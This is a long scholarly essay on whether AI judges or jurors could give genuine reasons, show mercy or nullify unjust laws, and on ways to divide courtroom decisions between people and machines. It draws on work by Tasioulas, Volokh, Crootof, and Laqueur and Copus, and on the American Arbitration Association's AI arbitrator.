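In *The Rule of Algorithm*, Tasioulas sets equity and mercy aside and argues that a machine could treat people wrongly even while it applies the law correctly. He begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The free doctor explains the illness, learns from the patient and gets his consent before treating him. Tasioulas thinks people in court are owed something like the free doctor's treatment, because they can reason about the law and act on it.

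A judge should therefore give the losing party a justification for the decision, and it should be the reasoning that actually led the judge to decide. Tasioulas gives the example of an image system trained to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers might be overwhelmingly correct, but researchers found that snow in the photograph was a deciding factor. An AI system deciding cases could likewise reach the right results from the wrong features of a case. An LLM can write a persuasive judgment, but the reasons it gives may have played no part in the result.

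In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi turns this worry into a claim about standing, though he rejects the argument from role-reversibility. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word and without error, what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in the wording of legal texts, including the parties' briefs. A court appoints the monster, which orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the human judge would have.

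When Tom asks why he should pay, the monster's only true explanation is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. A bad human judge might offer a poor justification for the order, but the monster's explanation is not a justification at all. An economist could still use the monster's market forecasts, because a forecast needs no moral or legal justification. A judgment does, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that the monster's decision is defective even though every word is the same.

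He then extends the conclusion to any AI system that reasons from correlations. The monster does so by definition, but whether real systems do is partly a question of fact. Researchers could test this by changing the legally relevant facts of a case, then the irrelevant ones, and seeing which changes alter the decision. If a system responded only to the relevant facts, that would be some evidence against his premise, though he could reply that the system was still tracking patterns. Eugene Volokh would not think the question mattered, because he would test AI judges only by how persuasive their opinions are.

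Neither writer's argument gives much support to juries. Tasioulas describes the jury as a way to bring ordinary citizens into the exchange of reasons between courts and the public, but jurors give the defendant no reasons. A judge who publishes reasons for refusing an unjust result fits both writers' arguments better than a jury can.

Tasioulas also worries that if machines decided cases, people might lose the skill of judging them, and with it the ability to criticise the machines' decisions. People develop this skill by deciding real cases, and he doubts that discussing hypothetical ones is a good substitute. A judge or juror who later had to override an unjust result would then have had little practice at recognising one.

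### The jury as a check on government

Fox argues that the framers of the US Constitution made the jury a check on prosecutors' abuse of power, and that modern courts have quietly taken away the jury's power to act as one. He is criticizing the courts, but his reasoning applies with more force to AI jurors. The government writes the criminal law, brings the charge and pays the judge. In a jury trial, it cannot convict until a group of people from outside the government agrees. If officials buy the AI juror, write its instructions or approve its updates, the government supplies that agreement itself.

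The court that tried Penn could not force his jurors to convict, but officials in charge of an AI juror could add an instruction never to acquit against the law. The change would affect every trial that used the system, and the public might not find out. A review of the role-reversibility article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell observes that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgments of guilt. The review attributes this to a concept of law that places the authorities above the citizens they judge.

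Paul Butler, an American law professor and former prosecutor, applied the argument to race in 1995. He thought Black Americans had too little influence over the criminal law to rely on changing it by voting, so he urged Black jurors to lean towards acquittal when a Black defendant was charged with a non-violent, victimless offence such as possessing drugs. For violent crimes such as murder, he wanted them to convict if the evidence proved guilt. Butler's jurors have standing because they belong to the community that suffers from the law's harshness. An AI system might predict how they would vote, but if its prediction replaced their votes, the decision would belong to whoever ran the system.

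One objection to Butler is that he asks jurors to treat defendants differently by race, as the jurors in the Till case did for a much worse purpose. He can reply that his jurors would not be excusing violence, but the secrecy of jury deliberations protects both groups of jurors equally.

The wider argument faces a different difficulty, which is that it concerns who controls the juror rather than whether the juror is human. Twelve civil servants chosen by the prosecutor would all be human, but they would be a poor check on government. An AI juror might be a better one if an independent body configured it, the defence helped choose it and outsiders could inspect it. Human juries also depend on the state to some extent, since courts summon jurors and can remove them.

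Human juries do have the practical advantage of being harder for a government to control. Each trial brings in twelve new people with their own views, so controlling verdicts would mean influencing thousands of strangers. If every courtroom used the same AI system, the government would have to influence only the people who maintain it. Using several systems from different suppliers would reduce the danger, but a government with the power to license suppliers could still influence all of them.

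### How fair people find AI judges

Simon's claim about public acceptance can be partly tested. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how fair Americans think human and AI judges are. For the first, in September 2020, they recruited 1,710 adults, who each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith. He lost in all three. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he asked for a light sentence for manslaughter after he robbed a bank and a teller died of a heart attack.

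The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered. Tasioulas and Ebrahimi Afrouzi instead require reasons that justify the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

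The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The table gives the average change in the fairness rating.

| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision instead of an uninterpretable one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

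People therefore rated the algorithm about half a point less fair. In the first experiment, the gap did not differ significantly between the three stories, even though the camera dispute depended on a simple fact and the sentencing decision required moral judgment.

A hearing and an interpretable decision raised the perceived fairness of human judges about as much as that of algorithms, so the gap would remain if both offered them. In the second experiment, the gap closed only when participants compared an algorithm that offered both with a human who offered neither. They rated the two about equally fair. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. They consider it realistic because many human proceedings involve no hearing, and an AI system might be able to provide one cheaply.

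The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts for 27.3 per cent. The judge's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and John's opportunity to put his own arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the gap could disappear as people come to trust the accuracy of AI systems.

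People who have been through the courts may feel differently. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, says that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more errors. Her report is informal and gives no figures, but the offenders had faced punishment themselves, while the participants in the experiments were reading about a stranger.

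The experiments mainly affect the third argument, from equity and mercy, and specifically Simon's claim that people will accept courts only if they have human judges. They partly support him, since people did prefer a human, but they also suggest that better procedures and greater trust in a machine's accuracy could remove much of that preference. They bear on Chakravarti's argument only if a verdict's legitimacy depends on what the public thinks of it, and she seems to mean more than that. Role-reversibility and the jury's role as a check on government don't depend on these ratings, because people could find a procedure fair even if the machine had nothing at stake or the government controlled it. Chen and colleagues warn that a court could stage long hearings that never change the outcome. None of their stories involved a law that required an unjust result, so the ratings don't show whether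 people would accept a machine's refusal to apply such a law.

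## The view that a machine can be built to show mercy

A court without human jurors could still refuse an unjust conviction if developers could build an AI juror able to do so. Such a juror would sometimes acquit a person who had plainly broken the law. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) offers an argument for accepting such decisions, although he wrote before any AI system could produce a convincing judgment.

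### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. An AI system and perhaps ten human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of evaluators, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the system persuades the panel at least as often as the average human judge, Volokh would let it decide cases. He compares this to promotion in a law firm, where partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust the lawyer enough to stop.

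The system he imagines would write the strongest opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each opinion was, and issue the most persuasive one. He would judge the opinions by persuasiveness rather than correctness because experts disagree about which results are correct, and one expert may find several defensible.

Volokh applies the same test to discretion. The evaluators can look for compassion, however they define it, as well as legal logic. If they still prefer the machine's decisions, he sees no reason to care that it has no feelings, because courts need compassionate judgments. In a lecture quoted in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it would be hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

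The test's result depends on what the evaluators reward, which is a problem for mercy. Volokh lists sympathy for a litigant's legally irrelevant life story among the prejudices that AI judges might avoid, and he expects retired judges to discard improper appeals to emotion. A panel of retired judges would probably mark down an opinion that called the defendant guilty and acquitted her anyway. An opinion that used a strained argument to find reasonable doubt might do better, so the test could favour systems that disguise mercy as legal reasoning. Volokh could tell the panel to accept open departures from the law, but he would then be deciding before the test whether the machine may show mercy.

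Volokh accepts that the test does not work for jurors, who give no reasons to compare. He would instead test AI jurors on whether they can tell lying witnesses from truthful ones in cases where the testers know the truth. That would not measure nullification, which can happen even when nobody disputes the facts. He notes that some people value juries for their democratic contributions, including nullification, and accepts that these people may want criminal defendants to be able to insist on human jurors.

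### Three designs and one defendant

Suppose a mother who has lost her job and health insurance takes a $300 box of insulin from a pharmacy because her diabetic son will run out that night. Cameras record the theft, and she admits it. The defence of necessity, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater and immediate harm, fails because a hospital across town would have treated the boy. The law requires a conviction, but many jurors would hate to convict her.

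Lawmakers could write an exception for cases like hers. They might provide that a person who cannot pay for prescribed medicine is not guilty of theft for taking less than $500 worth of it for a dependent child. A system programmed with that clause would acquit the mother and every parent like her. It would convict a grandmother who took the same box for a visiting grandson, because he is not her dependent. Anyone could read the clause in advance and check whether the system had applied it correctly, but it would not help defendants whose circumstances its drafters had not foreseen.

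A different system could predict what human juries would do. Suppose it estimates that 30 juries in a hundred would refuse to convict the mother. If it follows the majority, it convicts her and everyone in her position, although human juries would have spared nearly a third of them. If it acquits at random in 30 per cent of such cases, it recreates the lottery that Kahneman complained about. Its designers could set it to acquit whenever at least 20 juries in a hundred would, but then they would be deciding themselves how merciful the court should be.

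A model built to predict verdicts would also reproduce unjust acquittals. One trained on verdicts from Mississippi in the 1950s might well have correctly predicted the acquittal of Emmett Till's killers. The designers could remove such verdicts from the training data, but they would first have to decide which acquittals were merciful and which were bigoted.

In the most flexible design, an LLM applies the law but is instructed to acquit if a conviction would be seriously unjust. It might write that the prosecution had proved theft, that the mother took only what her son needed, and that punishing her would leave him worse off. It could acquit the grandmother for similar reasons. However, its verdicts would depend almost entirely on how it interprets "seriously unjust", which it learns from its training and any examples its operators add. It may also fail to follow the instruction. In *Judge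 AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) told an LLM to take sympathy into account, but it still treated sympathy as irrelevant.

The instruction would tell a machine what American and English judges refuse to tell jurors. Without it, a machine might never consider nullification. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports on a mock trial with three chatbot jurors. Eisha Jain, a law professor who discussed the trial afterwards, doubted that the chatbots could see nullification as an option or ask why the case was a criminal one at all.

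### Why published opinions teach little about mercy

A model that predicts juries or applies a general instruction depends on what it has learned, and most legal writing is a poor guide to mercy because judges seldom record sympathy as a reason. In an experiment that Posner and Saran later built on, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant than of a sympathetic one, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

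A model trained on opinions like these might learn that certain kinds of defendant tend to win, but the opinions would state only legal grounds for the result. Posner and Saran suspect that general-purpose LLMs have learned the official account of judging, in which judges have little discretion and simply apply the rules.

Other acts of mercy leave even less evidence. Jurors don't explain their acquittals, and when a prosecutor declines to charge someone, no court writes a judgment. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, wanted to simulate American juries but found court records unsuitable. Judges write them after the verdict, so they leave out much of the trial's uncertainty, and the public versions don't describe the jurors. Wu instead used an LLM to invent 500 cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed.

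Criminal judgments also tend to present the facts from the prosecution's side. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 real South Korean acquittals. They tested a leading model that its developers had trained on invented innocent defendants to correct this bias. It still predicted a guilty verdict in 82.93 per cent of the real acquittals.

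In Jeong and Lee's own system, an LLM argues for the defence at each stage of the reasoning, and the figure fell to 16.69 per cent. But in a smaller comparison on other cases, the share of guilty defendants who went free rose from 3.93 to 33.93 per cent when the defence lawyer was added. The artificial lawyer also looked for legal defences, such as self-defence or a lack of intent, so it would be of little help to the mother who took the insulin, because she has none.

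Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to decide cases instead of relying on what judges have written. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues did this in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (2022), which concerns Italian businesses that could not pay their rent during the Covid-19 lockdowns. They generated 600 cases, each described by 25 facts such as the tenant's loss of income, and asked 30 judges to what extent fairness required a lower rent. A model trained on the 557 answers differed from the judges' figures by about 11 percentage points on average.

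That partly answers Kant, who thought a judge had no definite measure for an award based on fairness. The model supplies a number, but it only estimates what judges would do, whereas Kant wanted a basis in the contract itself. Researchers could collect similar data on nullification by giving mock jurors the mother's case and many variations of it. But the jurors would know nobody was going to prison, so they would not carry the burden that Chakravarti thinks a verdict requires.

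### Human and machine jurors compared

Even a machine with good judgment would lack most of the legal protections that make nullification possible.

| Protection for human jurors | Position of a machine juror |
|---|---|
| They give a verdict without reasons | Its operators can log its reasoning and rerun the case with different facts |
| No judge can order them to convict | Whoever writes its instructions can rule out merciful acquittals in advance |
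| Their acquittal is final | The law could keep this rule, but prosecutors might rehearse the case first |
| Nobody can punish them for the verdict | It has no immunity to protect, and its owner can retrain or replace it |
| They deliberate in secret | Its operators can keep its deliberations secret, but it has no need of secrecy |

In the mock trial with chatbot jurors, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted a 17-year-old accused of helping to rob another student, although a judge had convicted the defendant in the real case on which the trial was based. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first but changed its position after an exchange with the others. All three wrote that the evidence did not prove he shared the robber's intent, so, judging by the log, they acquitted because they doubted the case and did not nullify. Nobody outside the jury room could have been so sure of a human jury's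 reasons. In Laura Kriho's case, for example, the court learned what she had said to her fellow jurors because one of them wrote to the judge, according to Justia Verdict's *A Fresh Look at Jury Nullification* (2017).

A log may not accurately show how a model reached its verdict, but operators can also rerun the case with one fact changed. If the LLM acquits the mother who stole insulin but convicts her when they change the insulin to perfume, they know the medicine made the difference. This works much like the list of questions the judge gave the jury in Benjamin Spock's trial.

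Solicitors Journal's *The (electric) lamp* argues that an AI jury would return the same verdict every time a trial was repeated. An LLM may not be that consistent. Suppose it acquitted the mother in 60 of 100 runs. If the official run convicted her, her lawyer could show that she had been unlucky. Human juries may vary just as much, but nobody can test this by repeating a trial under identical conditions.

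Reruns also weaken the finality of an acquittal. The law could still forbid a second trial, since that protection belongs to the defendant whether the juror is a person or a machine. But a prosecutor with access to the same model could repeatedly test the case against the mother before bringing it, adjusting the charge or the description of the facts until the model returned a guilty verdict.

Immunity would not protect a machine juror, because a government that wants different verdicts can have the owner change the machine. Volokh sees little reason to give AI judges tenure, since they don't worry about keeping their jobs, and he would rerun his test every three years to choose replacements. But tenure also stops a government from removing judges whose rulings it dislikes, and a machine juror would need some equivalent. Volokh's suggestion that the evaluators of an AI supreme court could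 serve staggered eighteen-year terms partly provides one, though he meant it to shield the court from passing moods.

The Second Circuit tolerated some nullification to protect the secrecy of jury deliberations. A chatbot can debate freely even when its transcript is public, so courts would not have that reason to tolerate its departures from the law. Human jurors can nullify even though courts refuse to call it a right, but a machine juror would probably need explicit permission to acquit against the law, and lawmakers would have to take responsibility for giving it.

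### Objections to built-in mercy

One objection is that a coded exception is just more law. Once the clause about medicine is in force, the mother has committed no crime, so her acquittal overrides nothing. This is correct, though it does her no harm. A general instruction to avoid serious injustice is different because it could override the law even though lawmakers would have to authorize it. Constitutions authorize pardons in the same way, and a pardon still releases someone from a punishment that the law imposed. This difference might fade with use. After a few hundred published acquittals, lawyers would know which parents the system spared, and a summary of those cases would look much like a written clause.

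People could also exploit an exception once they knew about it. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country whose state-sponsored "Judge.AI" decides cases and gives advisory opinions. Someone like the mother could ask it beforehand whether she would be convicted, and a person who planned to resell insulin could ask what story to tell. If the mother deserves an acquittal, it is hard to see why asking first should change that, although the pharmacy still bears the cost. The reseller would be lying about the facts, which is a risk with any defence.

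A harder problem is that lawyers could exploit a judging program's sensitivity to wording. Volokh warns that litigants could run the program on thousands of versions of the same facts until they found an irrelevant phrase that produced the result they wanted. Wealthy litigants already rehearse in front of mock juries, but he thinks such a phrase is unlikely to sway a human judge. Courts could keep the program private, but then outside groups could not test it for bias.

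Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the system ignore the lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. A jury-predicting model is probably the easiest of the three designs to manipulate, because any phrase common in past acquittals could raise its estimate, even if the phrase had nothing to do with mercy.

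The most serious objection is about scale. When one jury acquits the mother, the law of theft still applies to everyone else. If every court used the same model and it acquitted every parent like her, pharmacies would lose the law's protection against such thefts, which would be close to repeal. Developers or officials would have made that change without a vote in the legislature.

Defenders can reply that equal treatment requires uniform mercy. Legislators could also see the pattern and reverse it by statute. This is a good answer if the system's reasons are public and the legislature has time to respond. It is much weaker for a model that predicts juries, because such a model produces only an estimate, with no principle for legislators to debate.

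Uniformity also makes the opposite mistake worse. If the model fails to detect the injustice in the mother's case, it convicts every parent like her, and there is no juror to hold out for any of them. Volokh suggests letting several independently designed programs vote on factual questions. If courts extended that to mercy, the voting rule would matter as much as the programs. With five programs, one vote for mercy would free the defendant if conviction had to be unanimous, but all five would have to vote for mercy if acquittal had to be unanimous.

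Repeal by machine would also be easy to undo. That is reassuring if the machine makes a mistake, but dangerous if the law itself is unjust. After the acquittal in Morris, Congress could not stop the next jury from acquitting. If one AI juror had acquitted everyone charged under the fugitive slave laws, Congress would soon have noticed and could have ended the acquittals everywhere by ordering an update.

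## The view that people and machines should share the decision

A government would find it harder to change every verdict at once if people kept part of each decision. Most proposals for AI in court would leave people that role, usually because courts have more cases than judges can handle. Law professor Tim Wu told the Los Angeles Review of Books that replacing judges entirely was far-fetched and undesirable, but that software might plausibly assist them, as an autopilot helps fly a plane. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* raises a similar possibility for California's courts, with a judge responsible for every final decision.

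Whether a person involved in the decision will catch a lawful but unjust result depends on which cases reach them, what they see before deciding, and whether they may do more than correct errors.

### Codified and equitable justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman contrast two ideals of judging. Equitable justice relies on a judge's discretion and moral judgment about the individual case. Codified justice uses standard procedures to treat everyone with the same facts alike. Courts have long mixed the two, and the US sentencing guidelines moved towards codified justice well before anyone proposed AI judges.

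Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will push the mixture further toward codified justice, which suits systems that can process measurable facts cheaply and in great numbers. The companies that sell these systems have a reason to advertise consistency and emphasize human judges' biases, many of which are real. As courts adopt the systems, lawyers and the public may come to see discretion as a defect, which makes the next system easier to sell. Re and Solow-Niederman call this process value updating because the technology changes both the rules and what people want from the law.

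One of their examples is the old requirement that a murderer must have killed with a "malignant heart". If a machine could settle the rest of a case from measurable facts, bringing in people to judge the defendant's heart would look inefficient, and legislators might redefine murder without that requirement. They expect similar pressure on jury nullification and merciful sentencing, which could both fade without anyone abolishing them.

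The prediction is plausible, but values can also shift the other way, as federal judges' preference for advisory sentencing guidelines suggests. Re and Solow-Niederman accept that people who welcome perfect enforcement often learn to appreciate imperfect enforcement. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Americans gave human judges a half-point advantage in fairness. That advantage should shrink if Re and Solow-Niederman are right about the long run, but it could also shrink because machines improve.

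The four responses Re and Solow-Niederman consider include experiments, such as trying AI in low-stakes cases with the litigants' consent or under rules that expire after a set time. Trial and error is harder to justify when someone may go to prison. Developers could also code equity into the machine, but Re and Solow-Niederman think this would not work alone, because building mercy into a program would not stop people from valuing mercy less. Courts could also divide the work between people and machines. The jury trial is a natural place to keep people, although respect for juries might also change.

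The fourth response is for the government to shape the market. Courts might buy only from non-profit suppliers, or the state might build its own system. Re and Solow-Niederman call a larger government role the most promising response, though they recommend combining all four. In criminal cases, a larger role revives the worry that the government would control its own juror. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest giving a permanent role to institutions independently committed to existing legal values. That would help only if those institutions were also independent of prosecutors.

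### What a combined system gains and loses

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, examines how judges and machines could divide the work. At best, the machine provides speed and basic consistency, and the judge has more time for unusual cases. Courts also have an advantage over cockpits and battlefields because a judge can adjourn when something goes wrong. Crootof notes that teams of people and computers have beaten either alone at chess. That comparison is weaker now because chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess also has a clear winner, whereas a court may not know whether its decision was just.

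A combined system can also have the weaknesses of both people and machines. A judge who trusts the machine too much may approve a plainly unfair result and then take the blame for a decision she barely influenced. If she trusts it too little, the court has wasted its money. If some judges follow the machine and others ignore it, outcomes may become less predictable than they were without it, which would add to the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to remove.

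It is hard to get the level of trust right because people learn when to trust a system by seeing it fail, and in court each failure harms a litigant. If failures are very rare, however, judges may stop paying attention and lose their skill, as some pilots did after autopilots arrived. Crootof adds that judges who face more criticism for rejecting the machine's recommendation than for accepting it will lean towards accepting it. Experiments on reviewers can test these predictions.

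She also describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, programmers who had to follow the letter of the law wrote software that issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those who had to follow its intent wrote software that issued an average of 1.5. The programmers had therefore decided how lenient the law would be before any judge saw a case.

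Crootof expects such choices to be hard to change once a court has built them into its software. Retraining costs money, officials resist disruption, suppliers lobby, and most people never notice that anyone made a choice. She calls this technological-legal lock-in. Common law usually develops as judges respond to new problems and changing values, so a court that relies on old code could fall behind these changes.

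A human judge in the system might not correct results that become unfair as society's values change, because these results are ordinary and the system's designers usually reserve overrides for exceptional cases. American law, for example, long punished crack cocaine far more heavily than powder cocaine. A judge limited to exceptional cases could not have treated every crack sentence as an exception. A jury has no such limit and can acquit in a typical case.

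Crootof wrote before courts had LLMs, whose operators can change their instructions in an afternoon. Lock-in now depends less on technical limits than on who has the authority and motive to make the change. Lock-in can also be useful, and Crootof compares it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. A legislature could use it to entrench a rule that a person may always spare a defendant.

### Six ways to divide the work

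The table compares six arrangements by what people see, who explains the result and how an unjust result might come to light.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who gives reasons | Can it catch a lawful but unjust result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine drafts and a person confirms | The person sees the draft before deciding | The machine drafts them; the person adopts or changes them | Yes, if the person looks beyond legal errors |
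| A person decides first, then sees the machine's view | The person sees the case alone, then the machine's analysis | The person, including for any change of mind | Yes, unless the machine's analysis changes the person's mind |
| A machine flags unusual decisions | The machine checks every decision; reviewers see those it flags | The first judge and the reviewers | Only if most judges would have avoided the result |
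| An AI judge sits with a human jury | Jurors see the evidence that the judge admits | The judge, for legal rulings; the jury gives none | Yes, by acquittal, if the case reaches trial |
| A person holds a one-way override | The person sees decisions against the individual | The machine; the person only if the rules require it | Yes, if the result is too harsh |
| A random share of cases goes to people | People see only the cases they draw | Whoever decides the case | Yes, but only in the cases people draw |

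### A machine drafts and a person confirms

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It decides construction disputes on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the limit to documents excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is credible.

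Suppose a subcontractor does $80,000 of extra work at the main contractor's request. The contract requires written notice of any claim within seven days, but the subcontractor sends the notice a day late because a flood closed its office. The delay costs the main contractor nothing. If the deadline is strict under both the contract and the governing law, the subcontractor loses.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side submits its arguments and evidence, then comments on the machine's summaries of them. The machine selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, that arbitrator edits the machine's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis. The machine then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft,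 and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The arbitrator could therefore rewrite the draft so that the subcontractor wins. The rules don't specify whether an arbitrator may do this out of fairness alone. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the association promises that an experienced arbitrator checks every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness". In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a statement from June 2026, it describes a good arbitrator more conventionally, as someone who weighs the arguments and applies the relevant rules and law. An arbitrator who follows that description might check the deadline, find the draft correct and sign it.

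The subcontractor could not tell whether the arbitrator considered the flood or simply approved the machine's reasons, because the parties never see the draft award or the machine's analysis of the key issues. Tasioulas thinks the losing party deserves the reasoning that actually led to the decision, and here that reasoning may be the machine's. Publishing the draft beside the final award would show what the arbitrator changed, though losing parties would use any differences to attack the result.

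The American Arbitration Association does not appear to have published figures on how often its arbitrators change a draft. There may have been little to count, because Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026. The wording of the rules hints at what the association expects. By using the process, parties agree that the machine will make "a preliminary decision". An earlier version of the rules had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the February 2026 version adds "revising as needed".

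The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster. It gave similar figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025 and attributed them to early testing. These savings depend on arbitrators accepting most of what the machine writes, because reconsidering every case from the beginning saves little time. The pressure to accept drafts may matter more as the system expands. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association expects the system to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, where one side often wrote the contract and the other had little choice but to sign.

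### A person decides first

The association could reverse the order. The arbitrator would read the subcontractor's case and record a provisional decision with reasons before opening the machine's analysis. The analysis could not influence her provisional decision, and she would have to explain any change to it.

Suppose a judge provisionally excuses a late notice, then reads in the machine's analysis that the contract makes the deadline strict. If she had overlooked that clause, she should reconsider. If she had read it and decided that enforcing it would be unjust, she has learned nothing new. Writing down her first decision and her reasons would show which was the case and keep her from mistaking deliberate mercy for an error. It would not protect her from criticism if others could see that she had rejected the machine's conclusion.

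This arrangement takes at least as long as using no machine, so it doesn't reduce a backlog. It makes more sense where a mistake would be serious, as in sentencing. Judges may also prefer to use AI informally. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Eric Posner predicted that judges will increasingly rely on AI behind the scenes, without always admitting it. One federal appeals judge disclosed asking a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. If judges don't disclose such use, nobody else can tell whether they formed their own view first.

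### A machine chooses which decisions people review

In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus (2020) propose letting people decide every case and using a machine only to find decisions that deserve a second look. Appeal courts cannot examine everything, so they screen cases with filing fees, which put off poorer litigants, and quick preliminary checks, which miss mistakes.

Their system learns from a court's past decisions but ignores facts that should not matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day or whether the judge's football team had won. For each new case, it estimates the probability that the court as a whole would rule in the person's favour. The "degree of error" is the difference between that estimate and the actual decision, which counts as 1 if favourable and 0 if not. If the estimate for an asylum applicant is 0.95, the degree of error is 0.05 if the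 judge grants asylum and 0.95 if the judge refuses. A refusal would therefore go near the top of the list for human review.

A human judge gives reasons at each stage, and the machine never recommends a result. Laqueur and Copus think courts could safely publish the model, because someone who gamed it would gain only a second hearing. They also believe the model would avoid the lock-in Crootof warns about, since the court could keep retraining it on new human decisions.

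They define an error as a decision that most judges would consider wrong. They defend this definition partly by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority is more reliable than one voter if voters are independent and more likely than not to be right. For instance, if three judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

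This is a serious limitation for lawful but unjust results, because most judges reach them. Suppose 95 judges in 100 would have ruled against a woman who sheltered a runaway slave. A ruling against her would score 0.05 and attract no attention, while a ruling by a judge who found a way to spare her would score 0.95. The subcontractor has the same problem if nearly every arbitrator enforces strict deadlines. The system is good at finding people who drew an unusually harsh judge, but on its own it would also flag unusually merciful rulings for review.

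A court could flag only decisions that go against the accused or affected person. That would protect merciful judges but miss any injustice that most judges accept. Cases with a score near 0.5 might be more revealing, because a rule that half the judges already avoid applying may well be a bad one. Laqueur and Copus suggest that a court could review these cases if it wants to develop the law.

Operators could also ask an LLM to look for injustice directly, by finding decisions that follow the law but seem seriously unfair and sending them to a person. Unlike a machine juror, the LLM would not need permission to depart from the law, because the person would decide whether to do so. It would still overlook any injustice it had not learned to recognise.

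### Human juries and one-way overrides

If an AI judge presided over a trial with a human jury, most protections for nullification could survive, and the jury could still acquit the mother who took the insulin. The AI judge would rule on the law and the evidence and give reasons that a higher court could review.

The effect on nullification depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that machines might find some kinds of fact while a human judge applies the law. A Jotwell review of their article compares this to video refereeing in football, where the video generally settles whether a goal was scored but the referee has the final say on penalties and sendings-off. In a jury trial, that division would weaken nullification. If the machine's finding that the mother had taken the insulin and meant to keep it were made public, everyone would know that a jury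 that then acquitted her had rejected the law.

An AI judge could also limit what jurors hear, as human judges already do. If it ruled that the son's illness was legally irrelevant, the jurors might never learn why his mother took the medicine. And most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a power that only juries hold would not help most defendants.

A one-way override could cover cases that have no jury. The machine would decide, and a person could cancel or reduce a penalty but never add one. This would suit prosecutions, benefit claims and asylum cases, where the burden of sparing the individual falls mainly on the state, but not the subcontractor's dispute, where any money the arbitrator awards has to come from the main contractor.

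The person with the override would need to see the whole file, including facts that the machine treated as irrelevant. Whether they should also have to give reasons is harder to decide. Legislators could learn from those reasons which laws keep producing unjust results, but an official who has to defend every act of mercy in public may be less merciful.

A human reviewer could have too many cases to consider each one properly. If a machine ruled against 1,000 people a week and one official spent 40 hours reviewing the rulings, each would get 2.4 minutes. That official would probably become the figurehead Crootof describes. Reviewing only the cases in which someone asks for mercy would leave more time for each, but people who don't know they can ask would get no review.

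### A random share of cases for people

A court could also let a machine decide most cases and send one in twenty, chosen at random, to a human judge who never sees the machine's output. Judges would keep their skills, which answers part of Tasioulas's worry about losing the ability to judge. The court would have new human decisions for retraining the machine.

The arrangement would catch few injustices directly. If one case in 200 had a lawful but unjust result, human judges would see, on average, one such case for every 4,000 the court handled. It would also treat people unequally, since a defendant whose case went to the machine might have gone free if a person had decided it. Requiring defendants' consent would help, but all those who expected a human judge to be more lenient would want one.

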